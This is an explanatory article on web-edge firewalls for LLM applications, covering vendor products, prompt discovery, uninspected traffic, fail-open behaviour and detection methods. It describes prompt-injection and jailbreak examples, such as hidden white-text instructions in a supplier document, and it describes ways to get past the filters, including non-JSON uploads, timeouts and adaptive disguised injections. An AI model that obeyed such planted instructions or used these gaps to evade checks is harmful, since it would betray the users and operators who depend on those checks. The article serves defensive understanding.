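# Web-edge firewalls for large language model applications: how they detect attacks, rewrite risky replies and hold up against evasion

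## What an edge firewall for language models is

An edge firewall for language models is a filter on the public internet between an AI application and its users. It reads the messages that users send to a chatbot or similar service, and in some products the replies as well, and it can record, change or block them. These applications run on a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text in response to text. "Edge" refers to the servers that a content delivery network keeps in many cities so that web pages load quickly. Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly all run such networks and now sell such firewalls.

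### One question, from the browser to the model and back

Suppose a hotel chain has a booking assistant on its website, and a guest asks it whether the Lisbon hotel takes dogs. The browser puts the question in a web request, usually as one labelled field in a block of structured text, and encrypts the request. The hotel has pointed its web address at a content delivery network, so the request goes first to one of that network's nearby data centres rather than to the hotel's computers. A server there acts as a reverse proxy, which means it receives requests on the application's behalf, may inspect or change them, and passes them on. The browser's encrypted connection ends at the proxy, so the proxy can read the question.

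In Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps Reference Architecture*, the network first recognises that the requested address belongs to an AI feature, then runs its detectors on the prompt (the text meant for the model), and finally applies any rules the customer has written. The detectors run in parallel, so adding one causes little delay. They run even if the customer has written no rules, in which case the network only logs the findings. Cloudflare says its network is within roughly 50 milliseconds of about 95% of the world's population, which is a large part of its argument for running the checks there.

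If no rule stops the request, it goes to the hotel's application server, which adds the developer's standing instructions for the model, the earlier turns of the conversation, and perhaps the Lisbon pet policy from a database. The server sends all of this to the model, which may run on the hotel's machines or at an outside provider. The model generates its reply piece by piece, and the application server passes the pieces back through the edge to the guest.

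The edge handles the user's message before the server adds anything to it, and it usually doesn't carry the traffic between the server and the model. NeuralTrust's *Fastly* is a documentation page for a detector that runs on Fastly's servers. According to the page, the integration evaluates inbound requests but does not inspect the model's replies, individual tool calls (actions the model takes through other software) or traffic that goes directly to a model provider.

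### What the filter looks for

A direct prompt injection is text that a user types to make the model ignore its developer's instructions. For example, a guest might tell a hotel's booking assistant to forget about hotels and write a limerick about pirates.

In an indirect prompt injection, the instructions sit in a document, web page or tool result that the model reads while working. A guest review on the hotel's site could contain a line instructing any assistant that reads it to praise the rooftop bar. Fastly's *AI Feeling Out of Control?* says attackers hide such lines in web pages and support tickets, and recommends a firewall that inspects incoming requests. This covers only part of the problem, because a page that the assistant fetches from elsewhere on the internet does not arrive as a user's request. A support ticket does pass through the edge when somebody submits it, but at that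 moment it may look like any other web form.

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model produce content that its makers trained it to refuse. For example, a user might ask the model to play a rude comedian in the hope of getting insults it would otherwise decline to write. Jailbreaks differ from injections, which work against the application developer's instructions rather than the model maker's training. Products do not always distinguish between the two, and Cloudflare gives each prompt a single score for both.

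Personal data can leak in either direction. A guest might paste a passport number into the chat, or the assistant might reveal another guest's phone number.

### Why rules for ordinary websites fit badly

Websites have long had filters at this spot. A web application firewall (WAF) checks web requests against rules and scores. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, defines a rule as a set of criteria and an action to take when a request matches them. Fastly says its WAF can allow a request, tag it, limit how often its sender can make more, block it, or return a deceptive response. The hotel might have one rule that rejects any booking whose "number of nights" field isn't a number, and another that looks for fragments of database code that attackers are known to send. Both rules depend on someone knowing in advance what a proper request or an attack looks like.

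*Cloudflare announces Firewall for AI*, written in March 2024 by Cloudflare product manager Daniele Molteni, gave the early explanation of why this breaks down. Molteni used a bank as his example. A banking site has a fixed set of operations, such as showing a balance or making a transfer, and the bank secures it by controlling which operations each address accepts. A language model has no fixed set of operations, so a question about dogs and a demand that the assistant reveal its instructions reach the same address, in the same field, as the same kind of data, and differ only in meaning. Molteni added that a model usually gives a different answer each time, even to an identical prompt. This makes its behaviour harder to restrict, and it means that one harmless answer is weak evidence that the prompt is safe.

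Molteni also argued that language models don't separate code from data as conventional applications do. In a conventional application, users can reach the database only through defined operations, so a security team can protect the data by guarding those operations. Training data, he said, becomes part of the model, so it is hard to control how a prompt draws it out. A closely related kind of mixing matters more for prompt injection. The model receives the developer's instructions, the guest's question and the text of a hotel review as one stretch of language, and nothing in the format ensures that it follows the instructions and treats the review only as information.

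The argument is sound for injections and forbidden topics, but it doesn't apply to everything such a firewall does. Card numbers have a fixed format, and a flood of requests can be recognized regardless of what the requests contain. Molteni proposed to handle both with tools that Cloudflare's WAF already had. He also said the new product would scan prompts for "patterns and signatures of possible attacks", which is a little awkward given his own reasoning. Security Boulevard's *Cloudflare Unveils a Firewall Designed to Keep LLMs Safe* (2024) called it "essentially a bulked up web application firewall", which was fair for what existed at the time.

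Cloudflare argues in its reference architecture that nobody can write a regular expression (a formula that describes a set of character strings) to catch prompt injection, because users can phrase the attack in too many ways. The company concludes that other LLMs must guard against it. Fixed patterns are a poor tool for this, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a small trained classifier is another option. Fastly's *LLM Prompt Injection Detection at the Edge* describes one that runs inside Fastly's own edge servers.

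Molteni was also fairly careful about what he claimed a proxy could do. Working from a list of the ten main classes of LLM vulnerability published by OWASP, a software security foundation, he thought a filter in front of the model could reduce prompt injection, denial of service and the disclosure of sensitive information. He assigned poisoned training data, compromised components and badly designed plugins to the people who build and train the system, and said that a model with too much power to act needs proper management of its permissions. A year later Akamai's *Firewall for AI*, a product brief, listed data poisoning and model backdoors among the things its firewall protects against. Molteni's division is more believable, because poisoning happens during training, before any user's request reaches the edge, and a filter there can at best catch some of the resulting bad replies.

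### The definition, and the three actions

An edge LLM firewall is a WAF-like filter at the edge that reads the prompts, and sometimes the replies, of a language model application. It normally works alongside the older WAF. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps* documentation describes detections that complement a customer's existing WAF rules and work with any model. The detectors attach their findings to the request, and customers write rules based on those findings in the same place as their other rules.

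Akamai's brief describes three ways the firewall can then respond. It can monitor, logging the suspected threat and letting the message through. It can modify a reply, removing or altering the unsafe part before the user receives it. Or it can deny, keeping a prompt from reaching the model or a reply from reaching the user.

Not every product offers all three in that form. Cloudflare's customers can log a prompt, block it or return a custom response, a prepared message that the user sees instead of the model's own wording.

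### Three neighbouring safeguards

People easily confuse an edge firewall with other protections that do overlapping work. The closest of these to the model is its own refusal training. Developers train language models to decline certain requests, and this training is part of the model in every application, so it has some effect even on text that never crossed the edge. However, the hotel cannot adjust it and gets a different version whenever it changes models. Cloudflare's *Block unsafe LLM prompts with Firewall for AI* presents this as an advantage of edge firewalls, because controls inside models vary, whereas a security team can set a rule at the edge without touching the application's code. Refusal training also does not cover the hotel's private rules, such as a ban on discussing competitors.

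A guardrail library is software that the application's developers call from their own code, typically just before and just after they call the model. It can check the retrieved pet policy, the guest reviews and the results of tool calls, all of which the edge may miss, but every team must install it and keep it working. In Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps is now generally available* (2026), Rick Radinger of Newfold Digital, a web hosting group, said that most of the company's teams were adding their own safeguards and that gaps were inevitable at the speed they were moving. He wanted the edge product as a "fail-safe". This is a customer's remark in a vendor's announcement, but it describes a sensible division of labour, in which the library works close to the application and the edge filter covers whatever a team forgot.

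An edge firewall also has information about the sender, which a library usually lacks. Cloudflare gives the example of an injection attempt that has a browser fingerprint known from earlier attacks and comes from an IP address that has also been probing the customer's login page. A rule can combine those signals with the content of the prompt.

An AI gateway sits on the other side of the application from the firewall, between it and the model providers, and mainly manages traffic. Fastly (2026) launched one together with its firewall, under the name AI Runtime Control. The gateway routes an organisation's model calls through a single address, protects the credentials for each provider, tracks spending and switches providers when one fails, while the firewall evaluates the prompts that arrive from outside.

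In practice, gateways and firewalls overlap. Cloudflare sells a gateway that routes requests, stores replies for reuse and controls costs, and can also block or redact harmful content in both prompts and replies. According to Cloudflare's *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*, the firewall, like the gateway, uses Llama Guard, a model that sorts prompts into categories such as hate or self-harm. The gateway and firewall can also come from different companies. Zuplo's *Akamai Firewall for AI Policy* describes a gateway that first sends each incoming request to Akamai's detector and refuses it with a standard "forbidden" error if the detector returns a "deny". Many gateways now filter content, so they no longer fit the distinction in Akamai's current product page, *Firewall for AI*, between securing the delivery of data and securing the intent of a conversation.

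### Products and dates

When Cloudflare announced Firewall for AI in March 2024, enterprise customers could already use rate limiting and a tool that looked for card numbers and secret keys in replies. The part that would judge prompts, a large part of the product, was still under development. InfoQ's *Enhanced Protection for Large Language Models (LLMs) against Cyber Threats* quoted Buchi Reddy B, who runs the security company Levo. He saw room for such products but thought the root cause needed fixing, and said they might be "necessary but not sufficient".

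Cloudflare (2025) opened a public beta a year after the announcement. At first, the beta only found AI features on a customer's site and detected personal data. The product became generally available on 11 March 2026, renamed AI Security for Apps, and detected prompt injection, personal data, toxic topics and topics that the customer defines. Only enterprise customers get the full product, but finding AI features is free for everyone.

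Akamai followed in 2025, arguing in its launch statement, much as Molteni did, that existing WAFs were not designed for these threats. In a brief dated March 2025, Akamai offers the firewall either in line at its edge or as a service that scores texts sent by a customer's own software. Fastly's AI Firewall came out on 21 September 2026, and Lagonsin (2026), in *Fastly launches AI firewall & runtime control tools*, reported it as available the next day. Fastly calls the product a first line of defence that catches common threats and works best beside other tools.

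Firms outside the content delivery business are adding similar protections. In October 2026 the Russian security company Positive Technologies added an LLM module to its WAF, as CNews reported in *Positive Technologies научила PT Application Firewall защищать ИИ-агентов и LLM от кибератак* (2026). The module checks prompts and replies and can monitor or block them. It sits between the application and the model, as a gateway would, so it can inspect text that the application has already assembled. Fortinet, which makes firewalls for corporate networks, has announced a comparable service that can alert, deny or redact, according to ITWeb's *Fortinet expands AI security with FortiGuard Inline AI Security Service*.

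The products differ most in how they treat replies. Akamai inspects both prompts and replies, while Fastly's launch material describes evaluating only prompts. Cloudflare has been less consistent. An older brief, Cloudflare's *Firewall for AI*, promised real-time inspection of both requests and responses, but in the reference architecture the AI detectors run on incoming traffic, and the only tool for replies is one that can log sensitive data. On 21 October 2026, Cloudflare (2026) announced that its ordinary WAF could now match a request with its response to find successful attacks and exposed data that checking requests alone can miss.

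## Finding the prompt, and the traffic that goes uninspected

A firewall with a perfect detector can still let an attack through, because the detector only checks the text that reaches it. The request first has to pass through the edge. The firewall then has to recognize that the address belongs to an AI feature, find the user's words among the other data in the request, and finish its analysis within its time limit.

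### Which addresses lead to a model

Large companies often don't know everywhere their websites use a language model. Cloudflare (2025) described how its engineers looked for these places in its network's traffic. They first searched for the addresses that model providers use, such as the one OpenAI and Mistral use for starting chats, and found only a few. This makes sense, because a visitor's browser contacts the company's server at an address the company's developers chose, and only the server contacts the provider.

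Next they looked for server-sent events, which send a reply in small pieces so that words appear on the screen as the model produces them. That found more, but most applications exchange data as JSON, a text format made of labelled fields, and a model's JSON reply looks much like any other. So the engineers compared response times. Servers behind known LLM features mostly took more than a second to respond, while most other servers took less. The size of the replies didn't separate the two groups, but size divided by response time did so fairly well. By that measure, 80% of LLM endpoints (addresses that each accept one kind of request) ran slower than 4 kilobytes per second.

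About 3% of all responses on Cloudflare's network were that slow, but Cloudflare did not believe that models had written all of them. Some came from device health checks, and others from generators of QR codes, one-time passwords and invoices. An invoice generator fills in the same template each time, so its replies hardly vary in size, whereas replies in a conversation vary a lot. The engineers removed the known false matches and the endpoints whose response sizes varied little, which left about 30,000 endpoints.

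The post has no estimate of how many AI features the method misses, but it must miss some, because a fifth of the LLM endpoints were faster than the cut-off. The filter for variation probably misses others. Cloudflare's example of an AI feature without a chat window is a property valuation tool, and one that returns a price in a fixed template would look a lot like an invoice generator. By February 2026, Cloudflare was advertising "100s of heuristics" for discovery, so the current system may well catch some of what the 2025 version missed.

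Discovery also takes time. Cloudflare says it needs enough valid traffic to identify an endpoint with confidence, so the hotel's new assistant won't be on the list the day it launches. According to Cloudflare's *Get started with AI Security for Apps*, scanning begins only when the endpoint carries a particular label. Customers save the endpoints that Cloudflare discovered, add any it missed by hand, and attach the label. These steps are simple but manual, whereas the 2025 announcement had promised automatic protection "with no complex setup".

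Some traffic bypasses the edge. Cloudflare's firewall covers a model only if the request and response pass through Cloudflare, as Molteni told SC Media in 2024. *Securing the AI Edge*, a page by the cloud security company Wiz about its integration with Cloudflare, mentions AI endpoints that people can reach through a misconfigured DNS record (the entry that connects a web name to a machine) or an unprotected load balancer (a machine that spreads requests over several servers). Anyone who finds such an opening can connect directly to the hotel's server, and the edge will have no record of it. Ordinary WAFs have the same problem, and the usual remedy is to make the server refuse connections that don't come from the edge.

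### Finding the question inside the request

When the guest asks about dogs in Lisbon, the request may also contain a session number, the guest's name, the dates of the stay and the language of the page. The firewall has to pick out the question, which it does with a path, an expression that gives a position in the JSON. In the format used by OpenAI and most other providers, the path is `$.messages[*].content`, which selects the content of every entry in the list called messages. Anthropic's interface for sending many requests in one batch nests the same list two levels deeper. Cloudflare recognises the standard formats of the large providers, but the hotel's developers can give the field any name.

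If a request matches no known format, Cloudflare scans its entire body. This makes the firewall less likely to miss the prompt, but the detectors also scan fields that never reach the model. In Cloudflare's example, a customer's name beside the prompt triggers the personal-data detector. *Retest, Compare & Custom Extraction*, an unsigned training exercise from AI Security Bootcamp Lab, describes a similar case in which a shopper asks the assistant for product recommendations and the firewall may flag the email address in the shopper's account data.

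Cloudflare's *PII detection* lists thirteen categories of personal data, including names, dates and locations, and warns that a rule blocking all of them will produce many false alarms in most applications. A hotel would get them constantly, because a booking request almost always contains a name, dates and a city. Cloudflare advises customers to block only the categories that matter to them, such as card numbers. That helps, but a team that keeps seeing ordinary guests blocked may switch the rule to logging, which would no longer stop real attacks.

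The better fix is to specify where the prompt is. In March 2026 Cloudflare said customers would soon be able to write their own paths, and it was working on a feature that learns an application's structure. Check Point, another security company, has the administrator specify the prompt's location from the start. The administrator opens the browser's developer tools, sends the chatbot a message, finds the field containing it, and types the field's name into the firewall's settings.

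This is precise as long as the application stays the same. If the hotel's developers later add a box for special requests and pass its contents to the model too, a scan of the whole body would cover the new field, but a path that points only to the chat message would miss it. Cloudflare at least offers a way to notice when extraction fails. *AI Security for Apps fields* describes a value that shows whether the firewall found a prompt in a request, and something is wrong if that value is often "no" at an address where guests chat all day.

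### Requests that pass without a check

Even at a labelled endpoint, the detection handles only requests whose declared content type is JSON, according to Cloudflare's documentation of August 2026. Browsers usually send uploaded files in a different format, so if a guest attaches a letter from the vet to the question about dogs, the detectors may never scan its text. Releasebot's *Application Security Updates & Release Notes*, which reprints Cloudflare's announcements, shows no change to this between 28 October and 18 November 2026.

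The same release notes describe a sensible way to handle such cases in a related product, Cloudflare's scanner for malicious uploads. The scanner marks certain requests as "failed" when their headers contradict each other and it has not scanned the body. Customers can then write a rule for those requests instead of treating unscanned requests as clean.

Time limits can also leave a prompt only partly checked. In an August 2025 post, Cloudflare said that it gives each analysis two seconds and, if time runs out, uses whichever detections have finished. If the detector for personal data has finished but the one for unsafe topics hasn't, rules about unsafe topics have no result to act on for that request. Cloudflare doesn't say in the post how often this happens, but it may be rare, since the company load-tested the system with prompts of many sizes.

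The table below compares these gaps with those in Zuplo's *Akamai AI Firewall Policy*, which covers both prompts and replies. The documentation is unusually clear about what happens when inspection fails, though Zuplo's gateway is not an edge filter.

| Situation | What happens | Product |
|---|---|---|
| The endpoint has no LLM label | The AI detectors do not scan the request | Cloudflare |
| The request is not JSON | The AI detectors do not handle it | Cloudflare |
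| The body is longer than the part a customer's pattern rule can read | The rule misses anything beyond that part | Cloudflare |
| An analysis takes more than two seconds | Only the detections that have finished count | Cloudflare |
| The gateway knows the request format but cannot parse the body | The request continues uninspected | Zuplo |
| The gateway cannot parse the body of a successful reply | The reply passes uninspected | Zuplo |
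| The gateway does not know the request format | It refuses the request, unless the operator has chosen to skip inspection | Zuplo |
| The administrator has excluded the endpoint | The request passes uninspected | Zuplo |
| The call to Akamai's detector fails | The gateway returns an error, unless the operator has chosen to let traffic through | Zuplo |

### Failing open and failing closed

A filter that can't complete its inspection must either let the message through, which is called failing open, or block it, which is called failing closed. Failing open keeps the assistant running without protection, while failing closed means a fault in the detector can take the whole assistant offline.

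Zuplo's gateway mostly fails closed. If Akamai's service is down, rejects the gateway's credentials or rate-limits its calls, the user gets a "bad gateway" error by default. The gateway also rejects requests in a format it doesn't recognize, and blocks all traffic if its policy is misconfigured.

The exception is a request in a known format whose body the gateway can't parse, which passes without inspection. This is often harmless, because a model provider that can't parse the body either will return an error. It matters when software further along parses less strictly than the gateway and can read the body. Replies that the gateway can't parse also pass without inspection, and their text is already on its way to the user.

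Operators can change the gateway's settings so that traffic continues when a call to the detection service fails. Zuplo warns that an expired credential can then leave the gateway returning normal answers with no inspection, and recommends watching for a sudden drop in blocked messages. This is good advice because the system would otherwise look healthy. An attacker might also be able to bypass the filter under this setting by generating so much traffic that the detection service refuses further calls.

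Whether the firewall should fail open or closed depends on what the assistant can do. If the hotel's assistant only answers questions about dogs and breakfast, a few minutes of uninspected traffic are probably better than an outage, but if it can issue refunds, the outage is probably better. Cloudflare's two-second limit leaves little room for this choice, since it in effect fails open for any detector that is late.

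### The supplier's document

Better discovery, support for more file formats and stricter defaults could in principle fix all of these gaps. Indirect prompt injection is harder for an edge firewall to handle, because the attack may never pass through the firewall.

Suppose the hotel chain also has an assistant for its purchasing staff, and a buyer asks it to summarise a new offer on a linen supplier's website. Somebody has hidden an instruction in the offer document, in white text on a white background, addressed to any AI system that reads it.

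The firewall at the edge receives the buyer's sentence and perhaps a link. The buyer is honest and the sentence is harmless, so a perfect detector would pass it. The hotel's server then fetches the document over its own connection to the supplier and adds the text to the model's input, alongside the developer's instructions and the buyer's question. If the model follows the instruction hidden in the document, it might search the company's mailbox or send an email. The server carries out those actions too, over connections that start behind the edge, so the document, the assembled input and the tool calls never pass through the firewall.

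On the way out, the firewall sees the finished summary if it inspects replies. Cloudflare's *Log mode versus production mode* directs customers to the company's AI gateway if they want to see replies. How much checking the reply helps depends on what the attacker wanted. A filter can recognise a list of card numbers. But if the summary praises the supplier's prices or gives the wrong bank account for the deposit, it reads like any other summary, and the firewall has no copy of the original offer to compare it with. And if the assistant has already emailed the customer list to a stranger, the summary may not mention it.

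The buyer could also upload the document through the browser. It would then pass through the edge, but probably as a file rather than as JSON, so the problem with content types would apply again.

These attacks can also arrive through sources other than documents. The benchmark *LivePI* (2026) treats emails, group-chat messages, local files, web pages, responses from other programs and items in code repositories as separate "surfaces" for attack. *NetInjectBench* (2026), which covers AI agents that help run computer networks, adds support tickets and system logs. An assistant usually receives such material through its server's own connections.

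The gap comes from the filter's position, not its accuracy. The hotel's developers could send the linen offer to Akamai's scoring service before passing it to the model, but they would have to change the application's code, which an edge product is meant to make unnecessary.

A filter that reads the document can still misjudge it. *WebSentinel* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that existing detectors worked poorly on the pages that web-browsing agents read. Text-based detectors mostly look for explicit instructions, so they miss attacks that contain none, and they can also miss an instruction surrounded by a lot of ordinary text. Screenshot-based detectors miss changes too slight to see. WebSentinel extracts the parts of a page where attacks tend to appear, such as pop-ups, forms and comments, and has a language model check whether each part fits the rest of the page. Its accuracy was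 0.120 higher than the best earlier method's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The improvement depends on having the whole page as context, which an edge filter doesn't have when the server fetches the page itself.

### Filters between an agent and its tools

The natural place to check the linen offer is therefore where the tool's result returns to the agent. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested two filters there, which they also call firewalls. Both are language models with fixed instructions, and neither requires retraining the agent.

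Before the agent calls a tool, the "Minimizer" checks the data the agent is about to send against the user's task and the tool's description, and removes whatever the task doesn't require. If the agent includes the hotel's customer list in a request for a linen price, the Minimizer should remove the list. After the tool runs, the "Sanitizer" rewrites the result to leave out anything that looks like a planted instruction, and the agent reads only the rewritten version. The Sanitizer also receives the user's task, which it can use to identify what doesn't belong.

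The filters were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 949 security tests in which an agent works with simulated banking, travel, office and Slack accounts. The agent used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The results, in percent, were as follows.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved, no attack | Tasks solved under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.69 | 83.02 | 50.01 |
| Injection detector | 7.95 | 41.49 | 21.14 |
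| Minimizer | 18.15 | 70.01 | 50.03 |
| Sanitizer | 0.00 | 74.09 | 69.15 |
| Both filters | 0.00 | 58.41 | 58.59 |

The Sanitizer did best on its own. Adding the Minimizer did not improve security on this test and lowered ordinary usefulness by almost 16 points, because the Minimizer sometimes removed data that the task needed. The injection detector stopped most attacks but halved the number of tasks the agent could complete, which would make it hard to use in practice.

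The Sanitizer also had drawbacks. Without any attack, the agent's task success rate was about nine percentage points lower with the Sanitizer than with no defense. The error margins are about five points in each direction, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined the nine tasks that got worse most consistently and attributed seven of the declines to the agent's mistakes and two to the Sanitizer removing something important. The Sanitizer also needs an extra language model call for every tool result.

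On two other benchmarks, the Sanitizer reduced the attack success rate from 56.09% to zero and from 8.30% to 0.30%. On a fourth, Agent Security Bench, 16.33% of attacks still succeeded. The paper attributes this to the benchmark, where some of the attackers' tools return harmless-looking results and any use of them counts as a successful attack.

There is a good case that the benchmarks are flawed. Agent Security Bench forced the attackers' tools into the agent's selection even if the agent hadn't chosen them. When the agent was allowed to choose freely, the attack success rate against an undefended agent fell from 73.58% to 9.25%. In AgentDojo, some planted texts overwrote information the agent needed, so it could not have completed the task even if it had resisted the attack. Many of the planted instructions were also easy to spot because they used fixed phrases and formatting.

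To test the Sanitizer against stronger attacks, the researchers began with existing ones, then disguised injections as trustworthy background information, and finally used a language model that knew about the defence and revised its attempts up to ten times. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, 30.0% of these attacks got past the Sanitizer, compared with 75.5% for PromptArmor, an earlier defence that uses a language model to find injections and remove them. The disguised injections accounted for 12.5 of the Sanitizer's 30 percentage points, and the adaptive model for the other 17.5. On this evidence, firewalls are not enough on their own, although the Sanitizer is clearly much better than no defence.

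Bhagwatkar and colleagues assume that the user is honest and that any tool result may be malicious. An edge firewall is designed to stop malicious users, and it doesn't see the tool results. The hotel's public booking assistant could use both kinds of firewall, since strangers type attacks into it and guest reviews contain them.

Other researchers have put filters in the same place. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) also cleans each result before the agent reads it. *ToolFence* (2026) concentrates on the calls, especially those in which the agent uses a permitted tool with a value the attacker chose. For example, the purchasing assistant may be allowed to send email, but it shouldn't send email to an address it found in white text. A list of permitted tools would not catch this, because the email tool is on the list.

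*The Cognitive Firewall* (Lan and Kaul, 2026) tests an "edge" defense that runs in the user's own browser, where an extension looks for hidden text on the pages that an AI agent visits. Its finding that "edge-only defenses" miss 86.9% of attacks therefore does not measure how well Cloudflare or Akamai perform. The abstract describes the figure as a share of "semantic" attacks, which rely on persuasive wording, but the tables show that it covers all of the roughly 677 attacks among the 1,000 samples. The browser check stopped only 89 of them, even though about 240 used the visual tricks it was built to find.

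The rest of their system produced the more useful result. A language model on a server reads whatever the browser check lets through, and a final component in the browser, the "Guard", compares every action with fixed rules about which sites the agent may contact and whether it may change anything there. With only the browser check and the server model, 39.2% of attacks succeeded. Adding the Guard cut this to 0.88%, or six attacks. The authors used their own samples and don't claim that the mix resembles real traffic. The Guard also blocked 1.7% of legitimate tasks, because it blocks any plan that doesn't fit its rules.

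This kind of guard does not need to detect whether the linen offer contains an attack. It could block any email from the purchasing assistant to an unlisted address, but it would not stop a summary with the wrong bank account in it, because the rules allow the assistant to show the buyer a summary.

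## Detecting an attack in a prompt

An edge firewall receives the guest's message before the assistant has done anything, so it has to assess the message by its wording and can't rely on rules about the assistant's actions. Products differ in how they assess the wording and in what they check for.

### Three questions about one prompt

Suppose a guest tells the hotel's assistant to forget its instructions, write a limerick about pirates, and text it to her brother at a number she supplies. Three checks apply to this message, and Cloudflare reports each one in a different form.

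| Question | Answer for this message | Form of Cloudflare's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an injection? | Very likely | A score from 1 to 99, which should be low here because low means risky |
| Is the topic forbidden? | No | A "no" and an empty list of topics |
| Does it contain private data? | Yes, a phone number | A "yes" and a list of the kinds of data found |

The hotel needs separate answers because it should respond to each one differently. A guest who writes that he is thinking of ending his life has raised a topic that most lists class as unsafe, but he isn't attacking anything, and an error page would be a terrible reply. A guest who types a card number to pay a deposit is doing what the hotel asked. If a product merges the answers into one verdict of "unsafe", the hotel can't tell these guests from the one with the limerick.

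### Pattern rules

A pattern rule compares the prompt with a list of known phrases or regular expressions and flags it if anything matches. Somebody has to write the list and keep it current. The comparison usually takes little compute and needs no graphics processor, and when a rule flags a prompt, the security team can see exactly which words matched.

Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested the pattern rules in two open-source tools, Vigil and Rebuff, on 11,000 prompts that try to make an assistant reveal its developer's instructions. Vigil's rules caught 24.8% of them and Rebuff's list of phrases caught 33%, with no false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts. Both lists mainly cover attacks that tell the model to disregard what came before, but both tools missed attacks of this kind that used one verb absent from both lists. Rebuff's version was also much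 slower than Vigil's, so a pattern check is fast only if it is programmed well.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that patterns detect at most 35–45% of subtle indirect injections, based on three public collections of attacks. Patterns also flag harmless text. For example, a guest's message saying "ignore my previous message, I meant Porto" may well match a rule meant for attackers.

Patterns work best on exact strings. For a related product that checks what employees type into outside chatbots, Cloudflare (2026) recommends word lists or patterns to detect internal codenames. For a subject such as a confidential merger, it recommends a description in ordinary language, which can match a prompt that never contains the word "merger".

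Vigil and Rebuff also match prompts more loosely, by comparing their meaning with that of stored attacks. They convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings, and measure its distance from the embeddings of the stored attacks. Vigil's search caught 85.9% of the attacks with 1% false alarms. When attackers replaced letters with similar-looking characters, Rebuff's search caught 71.8% of the plainest attacks, but this rose to 99.7% after the researchers added examples of the same trick to the store. The method is therefore good at recognising attacks similar to known ones, but the store must be kept up to date with new examples.

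### Recognisers for personal data

Detecting private data requires different methods, depending on whether the data has a fixed format. For a card number, a regular expression first finds a run of digits of the right length. The Luhn checksum then rules out runs that can't be card numbers. It doubles every second digit from the right, adds the digits of any two-digit result, and sums everything. The total must be divisible by ten.

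A Cloudflare product brief uses 4111 1111 1111 1111 in a sample prompt. Doubling every second digit turns the 4 into an 8 and seven of the 1s into 2s, leaving eight 1s unchanged. The total is 8 + 14 + 8 = 30, a multiple of 10, so the number passes the checksum. A random sixteen-digit number has a one in ten chance of passing, so the checksum removes about 90% of accidental matches. If the hotel's booking references were sixteen random digits, about one in ten would still trigger a false alarm.

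Cloudflare detects email addresses and phone numbers, among other data. These have recognisable formats but no general checksum. Names and places have no format, so the usual tool for them is a named-entity model, a small language model that labels each word as part of a person's name, a place, a date or none of these. It needs labelled training text in every language it covers, and more computing than a regular expression. It uses the surrounding words to decide, which helps with ambiguous names but doesn't always settle them. If a guest asks how far the Paris Hilton is from the station, a model could easily label the hotel as a person.

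These recognisers find private data only if it appears in the prompt. Cloudflare also promises in its brief to prevent attempts to extract sensitive data, but its sample prompt contains a card number, which an ordinary recogniser would catch. A stranger who asks for the phone number of the guest in room 12 has typed no private data. Catching this attempt requires a detector that analyses the meaning of the request, but it is better to use an assistant that can't look up other guests' phone numbers.

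### Small trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled as attacks or harmless. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 is a widely used one, which *AprielGuard* (2025) describes as a lightweight multilingual model that labels each prompt benign or malicious. The larger of its two versions has 86 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while the models behind chatbots have billions.

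The classifier splits the prompt into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a neural network, which outputs one number for each label. If *m* is the number for "malicious" and *b* is the number for "benign", the probability of an attack is 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *m*)). With *m* = 1.5 and *b* = −1.5, this gives about 0.95. The firewall flags the prompt if the probability is above a chosen cut-off.

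A classifier score of 0.95 means that the text resembles the attacks in the training data more than the harmless examples. It doesn't mean that 95% of such prompts are attacks, and another classifier could give the same prompt a very different score. Commercial services also use different scales. To compare them, *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) had to convert Microsoft's whole numbers from 0 to 7, Google's from 0 to 3 and five verbal levels from the security company Lakera.

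Classifiers of this size are fast. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) measured about 0.03 seconds per prompt for Prompt Guard 2 on a data-centre graphics processor. However, these classifiers can read only a limited amount of text at once, so long prompts have to be processed in pieces. PIGuard, another small classifier, took about 0.03 seconds on most of the study's test sets but 1.1 seconds on the one with long prompts.

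Because a classifier learns from many examples, it can recognise attacks whose exact wording is new. Vigil's classifier caught 98.6% of Gakh and Bahsi's attacks and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless prompts. A classifier can also flag, with high confidence, text that contains no instruction. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), PIGuard gave the confirmation message "Password updated." an attack score of 1.00, the highest possible.

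### Language models as judges

A larger language model can judge whether a prompt is safe if it is given instructions. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025), the model receives a list of unsafe categories and the conversation, and has to write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and any violated categories on the second. Some of these judges, such as Meta's Llama Guard, have had extra training for this task. Others are general models, such as GPT or Claude, used as filters.

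The judge can also produce a score. Rebuff prompts a general model for a number between 0 and 1. Liu asks the model whether a text is an attempt to make the assistant do something the user didn't request, then compares the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its first word. This gives a fine-grained score without relying on the model to write a sensible number.

A judge can work from a description of a new category, without training examples. The drawback is the computing it requires. In Waibl and colleagues' tests, nearly all general models took more than half a second per prompt, and a thousand prompts cost between about 4 cents and $1.26. Specialised guard models with around eight billion parameters mostly took about 0.2 seconds per prompt.

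The results also depend a lot on the model and the instructions. Gakh and Bahsi found that Rebuff wrongly flagged half of the harmless prompts with GPT-3.5 as its judge, but only 2.1% with the newer GPT-4o. Waibl and colleagues found that longer instructions for spotting harmful requests raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5%, while a longer version without a list of categories lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to 86.1%. A customer who switches judge models would therefore have to test the instructions again.

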